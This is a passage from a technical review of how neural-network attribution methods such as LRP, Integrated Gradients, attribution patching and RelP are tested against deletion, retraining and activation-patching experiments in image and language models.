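| LRP, attention weights fixed as in CP-LRP | 1.20 | 1.09 | 4.95 |
| LRP, AttnLRP's attention rule | 1.28 | 0.95 | 5.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.16 | 0.07 | −1.58 |
| Gradient times input | −0.60 | −0.12 | 0.27 |
| Attention Rollout | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.89 |
| Random order | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.01 |

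The two versions of LRP scored highest on every network. However, LRP's propagation rules were chosen for each network using this same test, which gives LRP an advantage. That could explain its narrow lead over Integrated Gradients on Pythia-410M, but is unlikely to explain the large gaps on the other two networks. The paper does not state what replaced a removed gene in these tests, which makes the scores harder to interpret.

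The same study compares relevance with removal more directly. Another model predicts how a cell's gene activity changes when a particular gene is altered, and one of its inputs specifies that gene. Removing this input reduced the correlation between predicted and actual responses from 0.506 to 0.035. The input's relevance correlated strongly with the resulting changes in the output, with an absolute rank correlation of 0.814.

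The results for individual genes were less consistent. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used simulated data, so they knew which genes regulated which others. A gene's relevance identified its direct targets modestly but significantly better than chance, while masking the gene did about as well as chance. Relevance may be the better guide to regulation here, but if so, it measures something other than the effect of masking.

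### Unfamiliar inputs and retraining

When part of an image is removed, the score can fall because the evidence is gone or because the network was not trained on images full of grey patches. The second effect can be large. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with average colours, and a classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. When they trained new networks on photographs altered in the same way, accuracy was 63.53%. The altered photographs therefore still contained most of the information needed for classification, but the original network could not use it.

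RemOve And Retrain (ROAR) removes the top-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trains new networks from scratch and measures their accuracy. A check of the method used artificial data with 16 features, only 4 of them informative. Without retraining, even the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 useless features first, seemed to work because accuracy fell quickly as features were removed. With retraining, accuracy stayed the same until informative features were removed.

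On three image collections, the gradient, Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients did no better than a random ranking. SmoothGrad, which averages the attributions for several noisy copies of an image, did not help. Squaring the attributions before averaging them, or taking their variance instead, did much better than random. The experiment required training five networks on each of 540 altered datasets. It did not include LRP.

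The main objection to ROAR is that it never tests the network it is supposed to explain. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR's result as an indicator of which features matter in the dataset. In the earlier example where x₄ is an unused copy of x₁, removing x₁ would not lower a retrained network's accuracy, because the network could use x₄ instead. ROAR would count x₁ as unimportant.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the model they evaluate differs from the original, and that accuracy may not fall until every redundant feature is gone. They argue that if accuracy does fall, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model too. This is reasonable, but it doesn't help when accuracy stays the same.

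ROAR can also fail to separate methods. In *AGOP-IxG* (2026), the ROAR scores of five methods differed by only around 0.007 on two tabular datasets, where scores were about 0.4. On one of the datasets, removing the top 5% to 10% of features slightly raised accuracy for four of the methods. The test used a single ranking averaged over many inputs, so it provides little evidence about the explanation of any one prediction.

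### Masks that reveal the class

Retraining also creates a new problem. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or right of an image. A good attribution method marks the object, and the test covers it with a constant colour. The retrained network can then infer the answer from the position of the covered patch. Accuracy does not fall, so the test gives the method a bad score even though it found the right pixels.

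They express this in terms of mutual information, I, which measures how much one variable reveals about another:

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′).

Here x′ is the altered image, C the class and M the mask that marks the removed pixels. The left side limits how accurate a retrained network can be. The test should measure only I(C; x′ | M), the information in the remaining pixel values. But if the mask is visible in the altered image, as it is when a constant colour fills the gaps, I(C; M | x′) is zero and the left side includes everything the mask reveals about the class.

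This leakage can be large. Rong and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using only the masks and no pixel values. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for full images. A random mask contains no information about the class, so leakage puts informative methods at a disadvantage against a random ranking. This may partly explain Hooker and colleagues' surprising result.

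Rong and colleagues' alternative, Remove and Debias (ROAD), makes the mask harder to detect. It fills each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for direct neighbours and 1/12 for diagonal ones, and adds a little noise. If several neighbouring pixels are missing, it solves for all of them together. They used rank correlations to test whether this made the rankings of eight attribution methods more consistent.

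| Comparison of rankings | Constant colour | Noisy neighbour average |
|---|---|---|
| Most vs least relevant first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most vs least relevant first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With vs without retraining, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With vs without retraining, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

When removed pixels were replaced with a constant colour and the network was retrained, the SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients ranked worst of four related methods if the most relevant pixels were removed first, and best if the least relevant were removed first. With the new replacement, it ranked best in both orders. Retraining now made little difference to the ranking, so Rong and colleagues dropped it, which reduced the time per method from 3,903 seconds to 33. Without retraining, ROAD also avoids the objection that ROAR evaluates a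 different network from the original.

However, consistent tests can share a bias. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) processed finished heatmaps without using the model or the data, so the processing could not add information about the network's decisions. It often improved the ROAR scores, which they attribute to a bias towards blurry masks. They found the same pattern in ROAD. This may be because ROAD can restore an isolated pixel almost perfectly from its neighbours, but not the middle of a large gap.

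### When the test resembles the method

The value used to replace a removed input can determine which attribution method performs better in the test, even for a linear score. For example, the score x₁ + 3x₂ equals 7 at (4, 1). Gradient times input gives attributions of 4 and 3, so x₁ is removed first, while the gradient alone gives 1 and 3, so x₂ is removed first.

| Removal operation | Scores in the order of gradient times input | Scores in the order of the gradient |
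|---|---|---|
| Set the input to zero | 7, 3, 0 | 7, 4, 0 |
| Lower the input by 0.5 | 7, 6.5, 5 | 7, 5.5, 5 |

Each method does best in the deletion test when features are removed in a way that matches its formula. Picard and colleagues prove that for any linear model, replacing features with zero makes gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE optimal. They also conclude that adding random noise between 0 and 1 makes the gradient optimal. That proof appears to contain a sign error, because such noise raises each input by 0.5 on average, so the score stays lowest if the inputs with the smallest slopes are perturbed first. Their broader point still holds, since the best order under this noise depends only on the slopes.

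Samek and colleagues argued that their test did not favour LRP, since the test makes no use of conservation. That is true, but a test can favour a method in other ways. In a linear model without a bias, LRP's 0-rule equals gradient times input, so it is certain to score best if the test replaces features with zero. Other methods are even closer to the test. Fong and Vedaldi choose masks that minimise the class probability after a removal, which is almost what a deletion test measures. The benchmark by Pereira and colleagues includes feature ablation, which scores features by removing them, and evaluates it partly by removing features.

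In deep networks, Picard and colleagues compared more than 15 methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs and found that the deletion ranking changed greatly with the replacement. The insertion ranking was more stable, but this was because insertion starts from an image made entirely of replacement values and so favors methods that quickly restore something resembling the training data. About 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues subtract the deletion score from the insertion score to reduce the influence of such images, but in a test with 10 replacements and 12 methods, the resulting ranking still depended on the replacement.

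*On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) reports the same difficulty with medical images, where the absence of a signal can itself be diagnostic. The test results depended on whether pixels were replaced with the image's average, the midpoint of its range or the average of healthy patients. Since it was unclear which replacement was reliable, the study did not treat these tests as a meaningful measure of attribution quality.

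*A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses a generative model to make the altered images more realistic. For a vision transformer, the results agreed with those from blurring and from filling with average colours, which suggests that transformers cope better with unfamiliar inputs than convolutional networks do. But a realistic replacement can preserve the evidence that the test is supposed to remove. Picard and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A correct heatmap marks the snow, but the generative model replaces it with more snow, so the score hardly changes.

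One proposal is to search for a replacement image for each network that brings the activations before the last layer as close to zero as possible. These images removed more information than existing replacements and stayed closer to the training data. They looked very different for different networks, so a replacement that is neutral for one network may be informative for another.

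## Testing relevance by changing hidden activations

Deletion tests need a replacement value, and nobody has found a reliably neutral one for inputs. Researchers who study the inside of language models usually take the replacement from a second input that differs from the first in one chosen respect, instead of looking for a neutral value. They can measure the effect of this swap separately for each component, so they can compare the effect with the size of the component's relevance value as well as its rank.

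### Removing an activation or exchanging it

Activation patching uses two matched prompts. In the recipient-naming task, one prompt might be "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the other has the names swapped. The researcher runs the model on both, then repeats the first run but overwrites one component's activation with its value from the second. The patching effect is

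Δ = M(a′) − M(a),

where a is the component's activation on the original prompt, a′ its activation on the contrasting prompt, and M the measured output. M is often the difference between the scores of the two names.

This differs from removal even in the network with three inputs. The original input is (1, 2, 1), which scores 4, and the contrasting input is (0, 2, 1), which scores −1.

| | h₁ | h₂ |
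|---|---|---|
| Activation on the original input | 3 | 2 |
| Activation on the contrasting input | 1 | 3 |
| Change in score if set to zero | −6 | +2 |
| Change in score if patched | −4 | −1 |

Setting h₂ to zero raises the score because h₂ counts against the class, but patching h₂ lowers it because the contrasting input activates h₂ even more. The patching effects account for the score being 4 rather than −1, while the zero ablations measure what each activation adds to the score.

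*MIB* prefers contrasting prompts to constants or noise because each component then takes only values it would have on some input. This is an advantage, although the patched activation may still fit poorly with the unpatched ones. However, patching cannot detect anything the two prompts share, because a component with the same activation on both has an effect of exactly zero, no matter how much it contributes to the score.

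### One backward pass instead of thousands of runs

Activation patching takes a separate run for every component. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, estimates all the effects at once by assuming that the output changes in a straight line:

Δ̂ = ∇M(a) · (a′ − a).

The gradient ∇M(a) contains the slope of the output with respect to each entry of the activation. Two forward runs give all the activations, and one backward pass gives all the slopes. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) scored 32,491 connections between components of GPT-2-small in 1.6 seconds for 100 examples. Patching each connection would have taken 32,491 extra runs per example.

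In the small network, the slopes for h₁ and h₂ are 2 and −1, so the estimates are −4 and −1. The estimates are exact because the last step is linear.

Early evidence from real language models was much weaker. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, compared estimated and measured effects for the connections in a small model that completes the documentation of computer code. The estimates accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the measured effects (R² = 0.27), and the line of best fit suggested that they were about twice as large as the measured effects. For the worst outliers, Syed and colleagues moved the activation gradually towards its contrasting value. The output changed quickly at first and then levelled off, so extrapolating from the initial slope overestimated the effect.

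The estimates were still useful for finding circuits, the groups of components and connections that carry out a task. On two of three tasks, they were better than an automated search based on real patching at recovering circuits that people had worked out by hand. Inaccurate estimates can evidently still produce a good ranking, though Syed and colleagues note that the hand-made circuits are imperfect too.

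Attribution patching also fails completely for some output measures. One is the KL divergence, a common measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It is at its minimum, zero, when nothing has changed, so every slope at that point is zero and every estimate is zero too.

### Relevance patching

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the difference between the two activations but replace the slope with a number from layer-wise relevance propagation. LRP gives an activation a the relevance R = aρ, where ρ is the propagation coefficient. Relevance patching (RelP) then estimates the effect of a patch as

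ρ · (a′ − a).

If a′ is zero, this is −R. Ordinary relevance is therefore, apart from its sign, RelP's prediction of the effect of setting the activation to zero. A researcher can check this prediction by setting the activation to zero and measuring the actual effect.

To propagate relevance through GPT-2 and Pythia, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues froze the normalisation factor, used the 0-rule in linear layers, and treated each activation function as multiplication by the ratio of its output to its input. For Qwen2 and Gemma 2, they also split the relevance of each gated product equally. They used no special rule for attention. Because the 0-rule reproduces the gradient, RelP differs from attribution patching in GPT-2 and Pythia only at the normalisation layers and activation functions.

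They tested both methods on eight models, using 100 pairs of prompts from the recipient-naming task. The table gives the correlation with measured patching effects for attribution patching, then for RelP, rounded to two decimals.

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75, 0.97 | 0.98, 0.96 | 0.20, 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.67, 0.88 | 0.96, 0.98 | 0.55, 0.99 |
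| GPT-2 Large | 0.74, 0.85 | 0.46, 0.97 | 0.01, 0.96 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.73, 0.90 | 0.98, 0.99 | 0.51, 0.97 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70, 0.87 | 0.88, 0.90 | 0.50, 0.95 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.68, 0.92 | 0.93, 0.97 | 0.72, 0.98 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23, 0.55 | 0.40, 0.57 | 0.47, 0.62 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39, 0.77 | 0.94, 0.96 | 0.91, 0.95 |

The most striking gain was for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, where the correlation rose from 0.006 to 0.956. For attention outputs, attribution patching was usually good already, so the gains were small, and RelP did slightly worse in GPT-2 Small. Both methods were weak on Qwen2-7B, the largest model. RelP's best correlation there was 0.622, which corresponds to about 39% of the variance.

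Nanda had suggested that attribution patching fails in the residual stream because the activations are large and normalisation makes the response nonlinear. The results fit this explanation. For a tiny change, the gradient is exact by definition, so RelP must be wrong wherever it differs from the gradient. But patches are larger, and at that size freezing the normalisation factor seems to approximate the response better, even though it ignores a real effect of the patch.

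Like deletion tests, these correlations ignore the scale of the estimates. They also come from one task with three sentence templates.

In a second experiment, RelP had a stronger competitor. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues looked for the circuit that Pythia-70M uses to match a verb to a singular or plural subject. The components were features from sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few learned features out of many thousands. They measured a circuit's faithfulness as

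f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where m(N) is the full model's performance, m(C) its performance when only the circuit is active, and m(∅) its performance when every component has its average value. With Integrated Gradients or RelP, about 100 features were enough for most of the full performance, while circuits made of individual neurons needed about 1,500 neurons for half of it. The two methods did about equally well on most comparisons, and RelP did somewhat better on neuron circuits. Its main advantage was cost, because Integrated Gradients needed ten steps.

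### The second-order error

Zhang and Wang kept the gradient and asked how large its error is. If δ = a′ − a, the exact effect is

Δ = ∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder.

The first term is the attribution patching estimate. The Hessian H describes how each slope changes with the activation, so the second term measures how much the output curves in the direction of the patch. The remainder shrinks with the cube of the patch's size.

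Suppose the output is a³ and the patch raises a from 1 to 2. The true effect is 8 − 1 = 7. The slope at 1 is 3, so attribution patching estimates an effect of 3. Adding the second-order term, which is also 3, gives 6 and leaves a remainder of 1. Splitting the patch into two equal steps and recalculating both terms halfway gives 6.75, with a remainder of 0.25. Zhang and Wang prove that the bound on the remainder falls with the square of the number of steps.

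The Hessian of a large model would be far too big to compute. Differentiating ∇M · δ once more gives the product Hδ directly, at the cost of one more backward pass. The same calculation also provides a warning before anybody runs a real intervention:

reliability score = |δᵀHδ| / (2|∇M · δ|).

The score is the ratio of the second-order term to the estimate. In the example, it is 3/3 = 1, so the omitted curvature is as large as the estimate.

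This correction requires a smooth function. In the small ReLU network, the Hessian is zero everywhere except at the borders between linear regions, so the correction would miss a unit that switches on or off. The language models that Zhang and Wang tested use smooth activation functions.

In GPT-2-small, the method recovered part of the effect that attribution patching missed for one attention head that detects repeated names. The head's true effect was 0.765, the seventh largest of 144 heads, but attribution patching estimated 0.174 and ranked it 27th. The reliability score was 1.32, above the suggested warning threshold of 0.3. The correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th.

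For a broader test, Zhang and Wang averaged the error over the five components with the largest true effects and expressed it as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the later-year task, the model has to complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1742 to the year 17" so that the second year is later than the first.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated Gradients, ten steps | GIM |
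|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small, names | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 3.30 | 54.71 |
| GPT-2-small, later year | 44.06 | 33.80 | 23.33 | 32.98 | 41.35 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 17.26 | 34.07 |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.65 | 65.58 | 64.41 | 63.91 | 75.07 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 | too slow | 30.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 | too slow | 71.35 |

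Five steps of the correction greatly reduce the error in four of the five models tested on names, removing 82% of it in Llama-3.1-8B. On Pythia-410M, the patches are so large that a single step overshoots and doubles the error. On factual prompts, the error after five steps is still about a third to two-thirds of the range, depending on the model.

Curvature does not seem to explain that remaining error. The table's version of Integrated Gradients changes one head at a time, so with enough steps its estimate must approach the exact patching effect, but its error levels off near that of the five-step correction. On Pythia-410M's name task, the error was 18.47% with 35 steps, slightly higher than with 10. Zhang and Wang say the five-step correction, with an error of 18.03%, beats 35 steps of Integrated Gradients with less than a third of the computation, but 10 steps of Integrated Gradients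 had already done about as well.

The reliability score is useful for screening but not precise. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged components had such errors. On the name task with GPT-2-small, correcting only the components above a threshold of 0.1 gave 97% of the improvement from correcting every component, with 28% of the computation.

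### Local curvature and the rest of the network

Zhang and Wang conclude that the later network's response matters more than curvature at the patched component. For neurons patched before their activation function, the whole network's curvature was 2 to 66 times that of the activation function, and the correlation between the two was only 0.04. Correcting for local curvature alone produced errors above 750%, worse than making no correction.

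The conclusion is convincing for attention heads. Zhang and Wang patch a head's output after its softmax, so any curvature must come from later layers. The one-step correction reduced the typical error by 72% to 90%.

The case for neurons is weaker. By the chain rule, the effect of local curvature on the output is multiplied by the slope of the later network. The correction they tested, ½f″(z)δ², omits this factor, so its failure is little evidence against a properly scaled local correction. Their own measurements also suggest that much of the error for neurons patched before the activation function is local. On Pythia-410M, attribution patching had a typical error of 35.2% for these neurons and 4.3% for neurons patched after the activation function, and only the neuron's own activation function lies between the two points.

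### AtP* and GIM

AtP*, which Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues proposed in 2024, corrects the backward pass in two ways. It treats queries and keys separately because the slope of the softmax can poorly predict its response to a large change. It also suppresses selected parts of the gradient, a step called GradDrop, to address cancellation. Cancellation occurs when a component's positive and negative effects along different paths nearly offset each other, so a small error in either can hide the total effect.

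GIM addresses attention self-repair, in which other tokens take over the attention weight and the gradient underestimates the importance of an influential attention score. It removes the part of the softmax's gradient that causes this underestimate.

Zhang and Wang compared the methods on Pythia-410M's attention heads with 20 prompts. The error was 4.4% for attribution patching, 2.9% for AtP*, 2.6% for GIM and 1.0% for the second-order correction. They had to rebuild AtP* from its description, so the original might perform differently.

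For the five most influential components, GIM did significantly worse than attribution patching in 12 of 13 settings. GIM is meant to find connections that work together as a circuit, so this result counts less against it. If a token has a substitute, patching one attention score changes little. A method that reports the score as important may therefore be right about its role but overestimate the effect of patching it alone.

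### Features that a classifier uses and features that the model uses

Sparse-autoencoder features are popular because people can often recognise what they stand for. Zhang and Wang tested about 2,500 of them in each of two layers of GPT-2-small and found that estimates from attribution patching already correlated at 0.9996 or higher with the measured effects. The second-order correction reduced the small remaining error by more than 80%.

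In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) found far weaker agreement in the same model. They trained two classifiers, one linear and one with a hidden layer, to distinguish positive from negative film reviews using the features in layer 7, and explained the classifiers with SHAP. They then set individual features to zero inside GPT-2-small and recorded the change in its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

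Among active features, the rank correlation between the size of a feature's SHAP value and the size of its ablation effect averaged 0.20 for the linear classifier and 0.08 for the second classifier across 100 sentences. With the sign included, the correlations were 0.14 and 0.09. For the second classifier, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input agreed much more closely with one another, with correlations from 0.42 to 0.80 when averaged over many sentences. Agreement between attribution methods is therefore poor evidence that any of them predicts the effect of an intervention.

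Approximation error in SHAP can't explain the weak correlation, because for a linear classifier a SHAP value is exactly the weight times the feature's distance from its average. The most obvious explanation is that GPT-2-small does not use the features the way the classifier does. Zhang and Wang's estimates and measurements, by contrast, concerned the same output of the same model.

Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, also used attribution to explain the same quantity they later measured. They trained a module to edit activations so that a model behaves as if its prompt had been different, scored each edit with Integrated Gradients, and removed the edits one at a time. The median rank correlation between the scores and the effects of removal was 0.58 for one model and 0.68 for another. Half of the edits in each comparison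 were the highest-scoring ones and half were chosen at random, which makes them easier to rank than similar edits would be.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also changed sentences in known ways. When they added a clause expressing an opinion, SHAP identified the features whose activation had changed with an AUROC of 0.792, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they deleted the only opinion word, the AUROC was 0.520, so SHAP values, which describe what is present, were almost useless for finding what the deletion had changed. They suggest this is because a deletion spreads small changes over many features.

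### An attribution graph that adds up

Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (*DifFRACT*, 2026) directly tested whether conservation is enough. They traced which earlier features activate a later one in FLUX.1[schnell], a text-to-image model. For the tracing, they replaced the model's MLP layers with transcoders, networks that imitate a layer using sparse features, added back whatever the transcoders missed, and froze the attention weights and normalisation factors.

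When the set of active features is fixed, the rest of the calculation is linear. The contributions of the earlier features, the transcoders' errors and the input therefore add up exactly to the later feature's incoming sum, apart from a constant. But Mazur and colleagues dropped very small contributions, which left a median gap of 6.5% for image features and 4.2% for text features.

The effects of ablating a feature in this substitute model would match the graph by construction, so Mazur and colleagues ablated features in the original model, where attention and normalisation can change in response. For each of 86 graphs, they compared predicted and measured effects for all 870 ordered pairs of the 30 most influential features. The median rank correlation was 0.69 for graphs of image features and 0.56 for graphs of text features, and individual graphs ranged from 0.32 to 0.90. Earlier work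 they cite found an average of 0.72 in a similar test on language models.

The text graphs satisfied conservation better than the image graphs but ranked the ablation effects less accurately. Features also accounted for more of the quantity in the text graphs (84%) than in the image graphs (46%), where transcoder errors and other leftovers made up much of the rest. A more complete graph therefore does not necessarily predict ablation effects more accurately. The test used absolute values, so it did not check whether the graphs predicted the direction of an effect.

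### Comparing methods on whole circuits

MIB compares methods on the same models, tasks and contrasting prompts. Each method scores the connections in a model, and the benchmark builds circuits from the highest-scoring ones, at sizes from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. It then patches everything outside the circuit and computes the faithfulness f defined above, except that m(∅) is now measured with every component patched.

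Two metrics summarize the curve of f against circuit size. CPR is the area under the curve, so it is high for circuits that perform well. CMD is the area between the curve and 1, so it is low for circuits that behave like the full model. CPR can exceed 1 because leaving out components that oppose the right answer can make a circuit perform better than the full model.

In the benchmark's 2025 results, measuring every patching effect exactly did not guarantee a good circuit. On GPT-2-small's name task, exact patching had the lowest CMD, 0.02, compared with 0.03 for attribution patching. On Qwen-2.5 0.5B, exact patching scored 0.49 and attribution patching 0.15, while a version of attribution patching that uses Integrated Gradients and moves all activations together scored 0.02. Exact patching is slow, so it was run on fewer examples, which may explain part of the gap. It also tests each connection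 alone, and the effects of single patches do not necessarily add up when a circuit leaves out thousands of connections at once.

Zhang and Wang's 2026 results on the public test set are more recent. Each cell gives CPR and then CMD.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | With Integrated Gradients | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small, names | 1.19, 0.035 | 1.83, 0.032 | 2.24, 0.025 |
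| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, names | 0.27, 0.041 | 1.64, 0.019 | 1.76, 0.018 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, multiple choice | 0.86, 0.086 | 1.15, 0.070 | 1.33, 0.027 |
| Gemma-2 2B, names | 1.28, 0.045 | 3.29, 0.054 | 2.15, 0.054 |
| Gemma-2 2B, multiple choice | 1.47, 0.071 | 1.58, 0.078 | 1.97, 0.051 |
| Gemma-2 2B, easy science questions | 1.43, 0.037 | 1.60, 0.043 | 1.94, 0.017 |

The five-step correction is best on both measures in five of the six settings. On Gemma-2's name task, Integrated Gradients has by far the highest CPR, but plain attribution patching comes closest to the full model's behaviour. The comparison does not include RelP, so how it would rank here is still unknown, despite its strong correlations on the name task.

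### Accurate predictions without a sound derivation

RelP's results are the best evidence so far that relevance can predict the effect of changing a network. That does not make them evidence for the theory behind LRP, as the small network shows. Its upper layer computes 2h₁ − h₂, and the contrasting input changes h₁ from 3 to 1 and h₂ from 2 to 3.

| Rule in the upper layer | Relevance of h₁, h₂ | Propagation coefficients | Predicted effects | Measured effects |
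|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0-rule | 6, −2 | 2, −1 | −4, −1 | −4, −1 |
| z⁺-rule | 4, 0 | 1.33, 0 | −2.67, 0 | −4, −1 |

Both rules conserve the score of 4, and each corresponds to a root point. Only the 0-rule predicts the effects of the patches, because its coefficients are the actual weights. The existence of a root point is therefore not enough to determine which row to trust.

The successful version of RelP also depends little on root points. Its linear layers use the ordinary gradient, and in GPT-2 it differs from that gradient by freezing the normalisation factor and treating activation functions differently. It has no attention rule, so it can assign the relevance of a product of activations to both factors, which means it does not conserve relevance in general. The same formulas would predict the effects of the patches equally well if someone had found them by trial and error.

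A flawed derivation is also no reason to reject a rule that accurately predicts the effects of interventions, as long as we claim only what the experiments measured. For RelP, the experiments mainly measured the effect of swapping one component's activation between two prompts that contain different names. There is not yet evidence that RelP predicts the effect of removing several components together, or that relevance can be read as the share of the score that each component supplied.
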